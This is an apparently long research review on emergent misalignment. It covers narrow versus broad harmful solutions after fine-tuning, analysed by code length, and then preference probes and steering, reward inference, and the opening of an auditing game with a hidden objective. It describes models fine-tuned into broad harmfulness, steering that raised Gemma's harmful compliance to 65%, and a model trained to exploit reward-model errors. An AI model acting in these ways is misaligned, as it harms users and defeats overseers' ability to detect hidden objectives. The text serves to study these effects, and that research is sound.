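After ordinary fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, a chat model with 14 billion parameters and 48 layers gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and harmful answers to about 40% of general ones. Mixing in good advice on other subjects did not separate the two behaviors. When a sixth of the data was bad medical advice, the model still became broadly harmful. With about one bad example for every twelve good ones, the harmful general answers disappeared, but the model also gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

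A penalty on change elsewhere worked better. They minimized

L(total) = L(bad medical advice) + λ · D(other subjects),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and the fine-tuned model's predictions on advice about other subjects, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no harmful answers to the general questions. By contrast, *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) computes such a penalty on the training examples themselves, where it also works against the narrow behavior.

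The penalty had to be large to keep the model from learning the broad tendency. With a smaller λ, the model also gave no harmful general answers, but it began to give them when the researchers multiplied the learned weight change by a constant. It had learned the broad tendency, but too weakly for it to show. The comparison uses only narrow models that gave no harmful general answers even after this scaling.

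Soligo and colleagues compared narrow and broad solutions for three kinds of fine-tuning, each applied at layer 24. A steering vector is a list of 5,120 numbers that they add to the activations. A rank-1 adapter adds to a weight matrix the product of a column and a row of numbers, and a rank-32 adapter adds the sum of 32 such products.

They also got a narrow model by training for many rounds on very few examples: about 4 different ones for a rank-1 adapter and 15 to 25 for a rank-32 adapter. However, these models gave bad medical advice much less often, so they are a poor match for the broad solution.

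### Efficiency, stability and influence

Efficiency is the loss a solution reaches for a given size of weight change, where size is the norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights). The researchers measured it by multiplying each learned change by a series of constants and computing the loss on the bad medical advice each time. The narrow solution typically needed a larger norm to reach its lowest loss, and that loss was still higher than the broad solution's for the steering vector and both adapters.

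Stability is how slowly the loss rises when noise disturbs the solution. The researchers replaced the learned weights x by

x′ = √(1 − ε²) x + ε y,

where y is random noise at right angles to x, and ε sets the amount. At ε = 0 nothing changes, and at ε = 1 only noise remains. At every noise level, the loss rose more for the narrow solution, again with all three kinds of fine-tuning.

The third measure, influence on pretraining text, is how much each solution changes the model's predictions on that text for a given norm. The broad solution changed them more. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible reason. The researchers identified internal features that control broad misalignment in four open models, then searched a million web documents from a pretraining corpus for related text. They repeatedly found stories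 about villains and domination. A model trained on many such stories may already have a compact representation of a harmful character that fine-tuning can strengthen with a small change.

The difference in loss is partly expected, because a model that must also satisfy a penalty usually fits the original data less well. The researchers therefore removed the penalty from narrow models and continued training. Both the steering vector and the adapters returned to the broad solution. The narrow solution is therefore not stable under ordinary training, although there might be a narrow solution better than the broad one that this kind of training does not find.

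### The code length of a weight change

Efficiency and stability are related to the variational code, which counts the bits for both the weights and the labels. Soligo and colleagues did not calculate code lengths, and the derivation here is not in their paper.

For each number in the weight change, suppose that the distribution before training is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and the one after training is normal with mean μ and standard deviation s. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between them is

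ln(σ/s) + (s² + μ²)/(2σ²) − 1/2

nats per weight, and dividing by ln 2 gives bits. Here μ is the learned value and s is the imprecision with which the sender transmits it.

Adding up the μ² terms over all weights gives the squared norm divided by 2σ², so a smaller weight change has a shorter code. To see the effect of s, take the derivative of the cost with respect to it:

−1/s + s/σ².

This is negative whenever s is less than σ. In that range, a solution that tolerates more noise has a shorter code, because the sender can describe its weights less precisely.

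As an invented example, suppose σ is 1, the broad solution has μ = 0.5 and s = 0.5 for every weight, and the narrow one has μ = 1 and s = 0.25. The broad solution then takes 0.44 nats per weight to encode, and the narrow one takes 1.42. For a steering vector of 5,120 numbers, that is about 3,300 bits for the broad solution and 10,500 bits for the narrow one. The differences in μ and s both add to this gap.

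The best s depends on how sharply the loss curves around the solution. If noise with variance s² in one weight raises the total loss by hs²/2 nats on average, the total cost is lowest at

s² = 1 / (h + 1/σ²).

The cost per weight, including the extra loss from the noise, is then

½ ln(1 + hσ²) + μ²/(2σ²).

The first term is smaller when the loss is flatter, and the second is smaller when the weight change is smaller. The broad solution also predicts the training answers better, so the labels take fewer bits to transmit. If its smaller norm and greater tolerance to noise carry over to μ and s, every part of the code is shorter for the broad solution.

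### Why the measurements are not code lengths

Assuming that y has the same norm as x, the stability test adds noise in proportion to the size of the weight change, while s is an absolute amount. Suppose a typical weight is 1 in the broad solution and 2 in the narrow one, and they tolerate relative noise of 0.3 and 0.2. The broad solution is more stable by the test's measure, but the narrow one tolerates more absolute noise (0.4, compared with 0.3). The broad solution still has the shorter weight code when σ is below about 2.3, because its weights are smaller, but above that the narrow solution's code is shorter.

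This problem disappears if the sender can choose a suitable σ for each solution and transmit it for a few extra bits. The best choice is σ² = s² + μ², which reduces the cost to

½ ln(1 + μ²/s²)

nats per weight. This depends only on noise tolerance relative to the size of the weights, which is what the stability test measures. In the example, the broad solution costs 1.25 nats per weight and the narrow one 1.63. The relation between stability and code length is therefore closer than the one between efficiency and code length, provided that σ is free to vary.

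Code lengths are also hard to compare because different weights can define the same model. Doubling the column of a rank-1 adapter and halving its row leaves the product unchanged, but it changes the code length if σ is fixed. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) describes the same problem in ordinary networks, where rescaling the weights can make the loss look flatter or sharper without changing any output. A steering vector can't be rescaled without changing the model, so it provides the cleanest of the three comparisons.

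The broad solution gives a shorter code than the narrow one only when the message contains nothing but bad medical advice. If the sender also had to transmit the original model's harmless answers on other subjects, the broad solution would predict them badly and use many extra bits. With enough of these answers, the narrow solution would give the shorter total code. The penalty in training has a similar effect.

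*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* tested whether broad misalignment lies in a flat direction of the original model's loss, and found no such direction in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The directions in which published misaligned models had changed most consistently had about seven times the total curvature of random ones. A small change to the original model along these directions therefore has a large effect, much as Soligo and colleagues found for pretraining text. This doesn't contradict the stability result, which concerns the loss on bad medical advice after fine-tuning. The persona-subspace study did not compare narrow and broad solutions.

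### When the condition misfires

Turner, a coauthor of the paper, suggested another explanation in an online discussion of the work. A narrowly harmful model has to classify each question as medical or not before it gives bad advice. If it misclassifies a medical question, it assigns the harmful training answer a very low probability, which incurs a large log loss. A model that is harmful everywhere avoids this error because it doesn't need to classify the question.

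Suppose one word in each answer determines whether the advice is harmful. The broad model always gives the harmful word a probability of 0.5, which costs 1 bit. The narrow model gives it 0.6 on 95% of the questions and 0.001 on the other 5%. Its average cost is

0.95 × 0.74 + 0.05 × 9.97 = 1.20 bits.

The narrow model predicts better on nearly all the questions, but its average loss is higher.

Limiting harmful advice to medical questions can add many bits to the encoding, even though language models are very good at recognizing such questions and even if the model never misclassifies one. For example, a question about jaw pain might be medical or dental, and a model that assigns a 95% probability to medical may lower the probability of the harmful word by about 5%. This adds only 0.07 bits per answer, but about 440 bits over 6,000 answers.

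Turner's explanation concerns the bits for the labels, while the norm and noise tolerance affect the bits for the weights, so both explanations could be true. Turner's hypothesis can be tested. If it is right, the narrow model's extra loss should be concentrated on questions that are only marginally medical. If the extra loss is the same on clearly medical questions, such as those about insulin doses, the condition is probably not the cause.

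### Searching for a better-aligned solution

If a solution existed that fit the harmful data equally well without causing broad harm, a different training schedule might find it. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues looked for one by changing how the learning rate rises and falls during training. They tested 29 schedules on one model (Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct) and one dataset (risky financial advice).

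Lower training loss generally went with more harmful answers. The researchers looked for exceptions, pairs of runs in which the one with the lower loss gave less harmful answers. On sets of at least 200 test questions, the largest difference in harmfulness within such a pair was between 1.5 and 4.1 points on a 100-point scale. Larger differences appeared with 24 questions but shrank as the researchers added more.

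This agrees with the finding that the broad solution has the lower loss. However, the researchers acknowledge that the schedules may all have led to the same solution. None of the schedules included a penalty on change elsewhere, and the researchers leave measuring sharpness to future work. The study gives some evidence that ordinary training favors the broad solution, but it doesn't test whether stability is the reason.

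### How much depends on the model and the data

Models do not always learn the broad solution. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, trained 12 open models on insecure code with two random seeds each. Only two models became significantly more misaligned with both seeds than copies trained on secure code, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. Soligo and colleagues found the effect in every model they tested, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, but they used datasets of harmful advice that they had designed to produce it more consistently.

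In the insecure code runs where misalignment appeared, models had learned an average of 93% of the coding task by the last checkpoint before misalignment became significant. If the broad solution were the easiest way to write insecure code, it should have appeared at the same time as the skill. The skill and the misalignment were harder to separate with medical data, so we may learn little about insecure code from the measurements on bad medical advice. Betley and colleagues had also seen the coding skill develop before misalignment, but they doubted that stopping early would be a reliable remedy because both continued to grow. A checkpoint without significant misalignment may also have some that the test is too small to detect.

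Even when a model learns the broad solution, its harmfulness varies across prompts. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured how far each test prompt lay from the training data in the original model's activations. After fine-tuning, the model gave less harmful answers to prompts farther from that data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. This figure uses averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, at the layer where the correlation was strongest, so predictions for single prompts would be less accurate. Zhang and colleagues used activations from before fine-tuning to predict scores for individual questions, and their predictions explained 22% to 52% of the variation.

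Li and colleagues also rewrote advice as code and code as advice without changing the content, which cut misalignment by about half on average. In one model, the direction in the activations that separated harmful from harmless answers after training on medical advice was similar to the one after training on financial advice (cosine similarity 0.77) but unrelated to the one after training on insecure code (−0.04). In the model trained on medical advice, removing its own direction lowered the rate of harmful answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.3%. There may be several broad solutions, each easy to learn from a different dataset.

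Answer length can also distort such comparisons. In *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026), a model misaligned by risky financial advice seemed to recover after about 40 safe examples and then to resist further bad training. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and once the researchers matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again.

### Which tendency training installs most readily

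When Soligo and colleagues trained models on bad medical advice, with no penalty on other changes, the models became broadly harmful more readily than narrowly harmful. The code lengths measure how much information it takes to describe the change that fine-tuning makes to the weights, not how easily a tendency can be read from an existing model. The experiments therefore don't show that the original chat model had a hidden tendency to harm people, or that a probe on its activations would have found one.

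It is also unclear whether the measures can predict the outcome of other training. Soligo and colleagues note that the measures lack a strong theoretical basis and that nobody has validated them for prediction. The researchers already knew that ordinary training leads to the broad solution when they measured its efficiency and stability. A proper test would measure both solutions on a new dataset before anyone knew which one ordinary training produces.

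A neutral style would also be a useful control here. A researcher could train one model to mention the weather only in medical answers and another to mention it in every answer, then compare the two solutions on the same medical examples. If the general version were more efficient and stable by about the same margin as with harmful advice, its advantage would come mostly from not having to limit the behavior to medical answers. A much larger margin for harmful advice would suggest that broad harmfulness is unusually easy for a model to learn.

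## Task preferences inferred from choices and read from activations

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) started from a model's own choices, whereas the fine-tuning experiments started from a behavior that researchers had picked in advance, such as flattery or harmful advice. They had two chat models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B, choose between two tasks at a time, condensed the choices into one score per task, and trained linear probes to predict the scores from the models' activations.

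They report correlations and accuracies rather than code lengths, but both steps are attempts at compression. The scores are useful if they describe the choices in fewer bits than a plain list would. The activations are informative about preferences if they shorten the description of the scores more than the tasks' wording does.

### From choices to scores

Gilg and colleagues collected 6,000 tasks, including real user requests, competition math, harmful requests and prompts that set two values against each other. Each time, the model saw two tasks in random order and had to pick one and complete it. The order was random so that a habit of picking the first task would not look like a preference for particular tasks.

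The fitted score of a task is its utility, μ. In *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an earlier report on the Gemma experiments, the probability of choosing task A over task B is

P(A over B) = Φ(μ_A − μ_B),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Two tasks with equal utilities each have a 50% chance. A task that is one point ahead wins 84% of the time, and one that is two points ahead wins 98%. Fitting means finding the utilities that make the observed choices most probable, which are also the ones that give the choices the shortest code.

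Gemma's utilities were high for math and fiction and low for harmful requests. Utilities from three repetitions with new random seeds correlated at 0.94 with the originals. The utilities are behavior labels because they come from what the model chose, not from a description of the task.

### When a ranking shortens a list of choices

Anyone can fit a utility function to any set of choices, even random ones, so the fit alone doesn't show that a model has preferences. Economists have the same problem with people. Cueva (2026), in *Theory as Data Compression*, compares theories of human preference by description length:

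L = −log P(data | best fit) + log Σ P(other data | best fit to those data),

where the sum runs over every dataset that the experiment could have produced. The first term is small if the theory fits the observed choices. The second is large if the theory could have fitted almost anything.

This penalty can differ between theories with the same number of parameters. Cueva compared two theories of choice between gambles, each with two parameters. One applies a curve to the value of money and the other to the probabilities. Their penalties were 1.88 and 5.12 nats, respectively. When simulated choices came from the less flexible theory, two standard criteria based on parameter counts identified it 48% of the time, compared with 99% for description length.

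A model's choices between tasks can be recorded in fewer bits if they are known to follow a ranking. Suppose a model chooses between each pair of four tasks: a sonnet, a proof, a recipe and a tax form. There are six pairs, so listing the choices takes 6 bits, and there are 64 possible lists. Four tasks can be ordered in 24 ways, so only 24 of those lists fit a strict ranking. If the choices are known to fit one, about 4.6 bits (log₂ 24) are enough to identify it.

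But the code also needs codewords for choices that go in a circle, such as sonnet over proof, proof over recipe and recipe over sonnet. With Cueva's formula, a list of choices that fits a ranking takes 4.62 bits and one that doesn't takes 10.62. If the model goes through the pairs many times and 60% of its lists fit a ranking, the average is 7.0 bits, which is more than the plain list takes. The ranking saves bits only if more than 77% of the lists fit. Random choices would fit only 37.5% of the time, however, so a measure that subtracts chance from the success rate would count 60% as a success.

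That code sends a new ranking for every run. If the model keeps the same ranking throughout, the sender can transmit it once and then list the exceptions. Suppose the model goes through the six pairs ten times and 54 of its 60 choices agree with a single ranking. Encoding the number of exceptions takes 5.9 bits, and identifying which choices they are takes another 25.6 bits.

| Code | Bits for the rule | Bits for the choices | Total |
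|---|---|---|---|
| Plain list | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| One ranking of the four tasks | 4.6 | 31.5 | 36.1 |
| A separate winner for each pair | 6 | 31.5 | 37.5 |

Most of the saving comes from the model repeating its choices. With four tasks, the ranking is only 1.4 bits shorter than a rule that names a winner for each pair separately, so four tasks are nearly useless for testing whether a model's preferences form a consistent order. Ten tasks are much better because they form 45 pairs, and a ranking takes 21.8 bits, while naming each winner separately takes 45.

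Theories that allow for noisy choices also tend to compress better. Cueva reanalyzed an experiment in which people decided whether to cooperate with a partner. The best theory that only listed permitted outcomes beat chance, but it gave a longer description of the data than a uniform code did. Only theories with random variation in utility gave a shorter one. The formula for Gemma's choices also includes such variation.

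### What thousands of utilities cost

Counting the bits for the utility function matters more when there are thousands of tasks. The earlier report covers 10,000 tasks with about 15 comparisons for each. If every comparison counts toward two tasks, there are about 75,000 choices, and listing them takes about 75,000 bits at one bit each. An exact ranking of 10,000 tasks takes log₂(10,000!), or about 118,000 bits, so sending the ranking would make the message longer than the plain list even if it predicted every choice.

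Less precise utilities can still be worth sending. Gemma's fitted utilities agree with about 87% of its choices. If the sender assigns 87% probability to the option the utilities favor, each choice takes an average of 0.56 bits instead of 1. With 7.5 choices per task, this saves about 3.3 bits per task, so sending the utilities shortens the message if each one takes fewer bits than that.

The repeated runs suggest that they can. If two noisy measurements of the same quantity correlate at 0.94, each carries about

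−½ log₂(1 − 0.94) = 2.0 bits

about it. Sending the utilities at roughly this precision would cost less than it saves, though rounding them would also make the predictions slightly worse. On this rough estimate, which is not in either report, a utility function does shorten the description of Gemma's choices, but only modestly. More comparisons per task would make the saving larger and the conclusion safer.

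With a probe, the receiver can work out the utilities from the activations, without being sent one for each new task. On new tasks, the probe in the earlier report predicted 77% of Gemma's choices. That saves about 0.22 bits per choice, half as much as the fitted utilities do.

### Predicting the utilities from activations

The probes used activations from the token that closes the user's turn, in prompts that contained a single task. The model had no second task to choose from when it computed those activations. This makes it less likely that the probes only detect which text will probably come next in the answer, a possibility raised by a reader of the earlier report.

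On new tasks, the correlation between predicted and measured utilities was 0.867 for Gemma and 0.943 for Qwen. But a probe might do well just by recognizing math problems, if the model tends to choose them. Gilg and colleagues therefore trained probes on all topics but one and tested them on the remaining one. The correlations fell only to 0.834 for Gemma and 0.872 for Qwen.

The earlier report compares Gemma's activations with two other inputs on left-out topics. A correlation r can be converted into bits with the formula

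bits saved per task = −½ log₂(1 − r²),

which assumes normally distributed errors. It gives the saving from a finished probe and leaves out the bits needed to learn it.

| Input to the probe | Correlation | Bits saved per task |
|---|---|---|
| Small text encoder | 0.35 | 0.09 |
| Gemma before chat training | 0.63 | 0.36 |
| Gemma after chat training | 0.82 | 0.80 |

The text encoder in this comparison has only 22 million parameters, about a thousandth as many as Gemma, and another reader objected that it was an unfair baseline. With a larger encoder, the text alone did almost as well as Gemma before chat training. Gilg and colleagues used an encoder with 8 billion parameters in their paper. The activations of both chat models still predicted the utilities better than this encoder did, and the gap was wider on left-out topics.

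### What the activations add to the text

Subtracting the text probe's score from the activation probe's score can hide what the activations contribute. Suppose that a task's topic and its harmfulness each explain a separate 45% of the variation in utility, and that the text encoder captures only the topic while the activations capture only the harmfulness. Each input alone saves 0.43 bits per task, so the difference is zero. A probe that receives both saves 1.66 bits, so the activations add 1.23 bits to what the text provides.

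Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, measure this added amount directly. They train one probe on the baseline B joined to the activations φ, and another on the baseline joined to a vector of zeros. The difference in log loss estimates

I(φ → Y | B) = H(Y | B) − H(Y | B, φ),

where Y is the label and each H is the lowest average loss that a chosen class of probes can reach. The class has to be limited, because with unlimited computing power the text alone would be enough.

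Hewitt and colleagues applied the method to the old puzzle about ELMo's layers. When they subtracted the word vectors' score, layer 1 led layer 2 by 0.04 bits on coarse parts of speech. When they conditioned on the word vectors instead, the lead shrank to 0.02 bits, so about half of layer 1's advantage had come from information already in the word vectors.

They note that conditional probing also works with description length. For preferences, the researcher would run the online code twice, once with the text encoder's vector alone and once with the activations added. The difference in total length is the number of bits the activations save, after subtracting any extra bits needed to learn how to use them.

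Gilg and colleagues compared separate probes and did not train one on both inputs. Their result still shows that the activations add information beyond the text. With enough data, a probe on both inputs predicts at least as well as a probe on the activations alone, because it can learn to ignore the text. Since the activations alone predict better than the text alone, adding them to the text must improve the prediction. Given the correlations in the table, chat-trained Gemma's activations add at least 0.44 bits per task to a text encoder about as good as Gemma before chat training.

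This amount might shrink with a better encoder. Chat models tend to have similar preferences, so another chat model's activations might predict Gemma's utilities very well without containing any information specific to Gemma. A reader of the earlier report suggested checking whether a model's activations predict that model's preferences better than another model's activations do. That would be the most informative baseline for studying a particular model.

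### Preferences that change with the prompt

If a probe has only learned that certain topics are popular, its scores should stay the same when the model's preferences change. The researchers put sentences such as "You hate cheese" in Gemma's prompt and measured how its choices and the probe's scores shifted. On tasks about the topic named in the sentence, the two shifts correlated at 0.95. Across all tasks, the correlation was 0.65.

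They also fitted new utilities under these prompts. The new utilities barely correlated with the old ones (r = 0.11), but the old probe, applied to activations from the new prompts, predicted them with a correlation of 0.63. The probe also worked when preferences conflicted, such as on a math problem about cheese when the prompt described the model as loving math and hating cheese.

These results rule out a probe that only recognizes the topic of the task, but the probe could still be comparing the task with the prompt, which states the new preference in plain words. To test this, Gilg and colleagues gave Gemma the persona of Damien Kross, a character who enjoys cruelty, and scored conversations in which the model's replies fulfilled either a harmful or a harmless request. Harmful conversations scored 4.52 points below harmless ones without the persona and 1.15 points above them with it.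 For a probe on the text encoder, the difference went from −3.23 to −1.01, moving in the same direction without changing sign.

The sign reversed only in Gemma, and only with activations from the end of the model's answer. At the end of the user's message, and in Qwen at either position, the gap narrowed without reversing, much as it did for the text encoder. The encoder's scores also reversed in another test, where the model was prompted to lie. The reversal in Gemma is therefore suggestive but too isolated to show that the probe measures something that can't be inferred from the text.

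In a broader test with six personas, the probe trained on Gemma's default preferences predicted each persona's utilities better than the default utilities did. For Damien Kross, the default utilities had a correlation of −0.15 with the persona's utilities, while the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.24. The direction does differ, but the probe's prediction is very weak, equivalent to about 0.04 bits per task. The probe's correlation for the same character was −0.16 in the earlier report, so the result also depends on details of the setup.

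Results were mixed when the persona came from training. For eleven versions of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned to have different characters, a probe trained on the ordinary model again predicted each version's utilities better than the ordinary model's own utilities did. But when Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen to be a sadist, the predictions of the probe trained on ordinary Qwen had a correlation of −0.10 with the sadist's utilities. A new probe trained on the sadist's activations reached 0.71, so the preferences were still readable, but in a different direction, and an auditor who relied on the original probe would have missed them.

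### Steering Gemma's choices

To test whether the probe's direction affects choices, the researchers added it to the activations at one task's tokens and subtracted it at the other's. The effect in the earlier report was weak but statistically significant. Across 300 pairs on which Gemma had no firm preference, this steering shifted the probability of choosing a task by about 17 percentage points, while random directions had an average effect near zero.

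Steering has a far stronger effect in the later paper. At layer 23, it moved the probability of choosing a task from about 0.01 to 0.99, even when one task was harmful and the other harmless. The choice of layer probably explains much of the difference. The earlier probe came from layer 31, close to where preferences are easiest to read, but steering works best between layers 17 and 26. Gilg and colleagues chose the range of steering strengths after seeing the results, so the exact endpoints are exploratory, though an effect this large is unlikely to depend on them.

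Qwen's utilities were easier to predict than Gemma's, with a saving of about 1.6 bits per task compared with 1.0, but steering along the direction changed Qwen's choices by only 0.06, compared with 0.94 for Gemma. The Qwen test was a pilot with ten pairs of tasks, and steering methods may need adapting to Qwen's architecture, which sends each token through only some of the network.

Gemma did not need the direction either. When the researchers erased it at layer 23, the model made the same choice on 98% to 99% of pairs. Erasing a random direction changed more choices, with agreement between 75% and 96%, which is surprising in a space of 5,376 dimensions. The researchers think the choice depends on many other directions, but acknowledge that removing one dimension may be too small a change. Either way, the experiments show that the direction can shift Gemma's choices but don't show that Gemma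 normally relies on it.

The direction also seems to represent more than task preferences, possibly something closer to general approval. The same probe scored true statements higher than false ones, and steering along the direction raised Gemma's compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%.

### Splitting behavior into a planner and a reward

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) raises an objection that applies even to an observer who knows exactly what an agent would do in every situation. The paper describes the agent by a reward R, which measures how much the agent wants each outcome, and a planner p, which turns the reward into behavior. The planner contains all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the policy, π = p(R), and must infer the reward from it.

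Any reward at all fits the policy if the planner is strange enough. Philosophers and scientists usually deal with such problems by preferring the simplest explanation, but here three absurd explanations are among the simplest:

| Planner | Reward | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Follows π whatever the reward | Zero for everything | The agent wants nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action in π, 0 for others | The agent always does exactly what it wants |
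| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action in π, 0 for others | The agent always does what it wants least |

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by K, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. Anyone who has a planner and a reward can compute the policy by applying one to the other, which takes only a short extra instruction:

K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + c.

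Another short instruction turns the policy into any of the absurd pairs, so

K(absurd pair) ≤ K(π) + c′ ≤ K(p, R) + c + c′.

This holds for every pair that fits the behavior, including the true one, so the absurd pairs are at most a small constant longer than the true pair.

They also argue that the true pair is probably much longer. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for wine and chocolate. A policy already contains what people paid, but not how much of each payment was a mistake. An explanation of what they really wanted has to add that information. They give qualitative support for this conjecture but don't prove it.

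The main result doesn't depend on it, because every explanation has an exact opposite that fits the same behavior. If an agent wants R and is good at getting it, its behavior equally fits an agent that wants −R and is just as good at getting the reverse of what it wants. Describing the second agent takes almost no extra bits, because it only adds two minus signs to the description of the first.

The same ambiguity exists in Gemma's utilities. Flipping the sign of every utility and changing the formula to Φ(μ_B − μ_A) leaves the probability of every choice unchanged, and therefore the code length too. Gilg and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that Gemma tends to choose what it prefers, which description length cannot justify.

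### Replies to the objection

Armstrong and Mindermann consider several ways to make simplicity favor the true pair. Program length depends on the programming language, and some language must give that pair a short description, but nobody could identify the language without already knowing the pair. Counting computing time as well doesn't help, because the absurd pairs can run about as fast as the policy itself.

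Another proposal is to require the planner and the reward to be about equally complex. This excludes all three absurd pairs, because each has a trivial planner or a trivial reward. But someone could divide the possible situations into two groups and use a different absurd pair for each, which spreads the complexity more evenly between planner and reward. The requirement also doesn't exclude the opposite explanation, whose planner and reward are just as complex as the originals.

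Looking inside the agent is more promising. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls. She may want to win the money, or she may love Bob and want him to win. If her program estimates her chances of winning from the cards and calls when they are above one half, she seems to want the money. If it estimates them from Bob's confident behavior and calls when they are below one half, she seems to want to lose. The programs make the same decision in this hand but compute it differently.

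This only works if the observer knows what the parts of the program mean. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a variable named "chance of winning" might represent something else. A probe has the same limitation. Its labels come from choices, so the high end of its scale means "chosen more often" until other evidence shows that it means "wanted". Gilg and colleagues found some evidence of this kind when steering toward the high end raised Gemma's stated willingness to do a task from 0 to 12 on a scale that ended at 10. This favors reading the high end as "wanted", provided that Gemma uses words like "willing" roughly as people do.

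Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs assumptions about what counts as rational behavior or a likely reward, and that observation can't supply them. People evidently share such assumptions, since they often agree about what others want.

The objection seems much less damaging for preferences than for goals. A preference is only a pattern in a model's choices, and every explanation predicts the same choices, so the utilities summarize it correctly whichever explanation is true. A claim about a goal usually also implies that some of the model's actions were mistakes, or predicts what the model would do with better planning. Such a claim depends on the split between planner and reward, which a shorter code won't settle unless researchers trained the goal into the model and already know what it is.

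### Beliefs and costs in medical decisions

A milder form of the problem arises with ordinary decisions, because a choice depends on what the model believes as well as what it wants. Suppose a model diagnoses an illness whenever the evidence reaches a certain strength. If it believes that the chance of illness at that point is p, a rational chooser with that threshold treats a missed illness as

(1 − p) / p

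times as bad as a false alarm. If p is 20%, the ratio is 4, and if p is 50%, the ratio is 1. The same diagnoses therefore imply very different preferences.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, dealt with this by asking for beliefs separately from decisions. They gave models patient descriptions in four areas, such as heart disease and diabetes, and asked how likely each patient was to have the condition. In another conversation, they asked the model to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer the decision. They then found the penalties for missed illnesses, false alarms and deferrals that best explained the decisions, and counted how often the model's decision was the best one given its stated probability and those penalties.

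The table shows these percentages. The second column uses costs the model reported, and the last two use costs fitted to its decisions.

| Model | Reported costs | Fitted costs | Fitted costs, with the model's probability in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2 | 82.2 | 86.9 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0 | 74.6 | 100.0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8 | 61.3 | 85.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2 | 73.1 | 94.5 |

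The models made fairly consistent choices but described their own priorities poorly, so asking a model about its priorities evidently can't replace observing its choices.

But the percentages probably overstate consistency. In some settings, models deferred almost every time, and a model that always defers is perfectly consistent with a near-zero cost of deferring. A fairer test would be whether the fitted costs help encode the model's decisions in fewer bits than a code based only on how often the model makes each decision.

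Beliefs and preferences were also hard to separate. When the researchers put the true probability in the prompt, the models' implied costs changed too, and they deferred less. A prediction that updated only the beliefs had a correlation of −0.26 with the actual improvement in the decisions, while one that also used the new implied costs had a correlation of 0.75. A utility function fitted to one style of prompt may therefore not describe the same model's choices under another.

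### A distribution over possible rewards

When many rewards fit the same behavior, a single best estimate suggests more certainty than the data support. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) instead estimated a probability distribution over rewards. They trained small models (up to about 1 billion parameters) to write less toxic text, using rewards based on a toxicity classifier. They then tried to recover that reward by comparing the trained models' continuations with the original models'.

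Their reward is a weighted sum of features, R(o) = θ · φ(o), where φ(o) is the average of a language model's internal vectors for the text o. For a pair of texts, the probability that the trained model's continuation is the better one is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−α θ · Δφ)),

where Δφ is the difference between their features and α is a fixed constant. They start with a broad normal distribution over the weights θ and update it in five rounds, each with a fifth of the data.

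The distribution narrowed in every round, and Bou and colleagues interpret this as a reduction in ambiguity. But under their formula it would narrow whatever the data said. At the optimum of their method, each new pair adds the average of

α² (Δφᵢ)² P(1 − P)

to the precision of weight i, which is 1 divided by its variance. This amount is never negative, whichever text was better, so the distribution would also narrow if someone shuffled the labels. Narrowing shows that the method has processed more data, not that it has found the right reward.

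A better test is to train a model with the recovered reward. When the researchers used the average reward after the first round, the original model learned to exploit it by writing repetitive text that broke off abruptly. With rewards from later rounds, toxicity fell about as much as with the real classifier. Bou and colleagues extended the method to preferences about helpfulness in the version they presented at ICLR 2026.

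The distribution does not cover the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. The formula for P assumes a planner that tends to favor the text with the higher reward. P stays the same if α and θ both change sign, but the method excludes negative values of α. The labels record which model wrote each text, not a model's choice between the two, so the recovered reward describes how training changed the model's writing.

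In *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026) approximate the reward score used in training with a weighted list of a few objectives in plain English. For several public reward models, these lists captured more than 90% of the reward's behavior. Limiting the number of objectives resembles compression, but they measure the remaining error rather than the number of bits. The list also describes what training rewarded, which may differ from what the model learned to pursue.

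Bou and colleagues come very close to a code length for preference labels. To fit the distribution q over weights, they maximize

E[log P(labels | θ)] − KL(q ‖ prior).

Reversing the sign of this quantity and dividing by ln 2 gives the length of the variational code in bits. Adding up the five rounds would give a total for all the labels, which could be compared with 1 bit per pair for guessing. The researchers publish accuracy, calibration and the width of the distribution, but the width is no substitute for the total. If someone shuffled the labels, the distribution would still narrow, but the code would not get shorter than guessing.

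## Models trained to have a known hidden objective

Researchers can't tell which goal a model has from its choices alone, but they can check a claim about its goal if they trained that goal into the model themselves. Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) describes an exercise in which one group of researchers secretly gave a model an objective and four other teams tried to find out what it was.

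### The auditing game

Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a second network that scores answers to imitate human judgment. The researchers made up 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving a high score to any recipe that contains chocolate. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented articles and papers that described these errors as real, and then trained it to exploit 47 of them.

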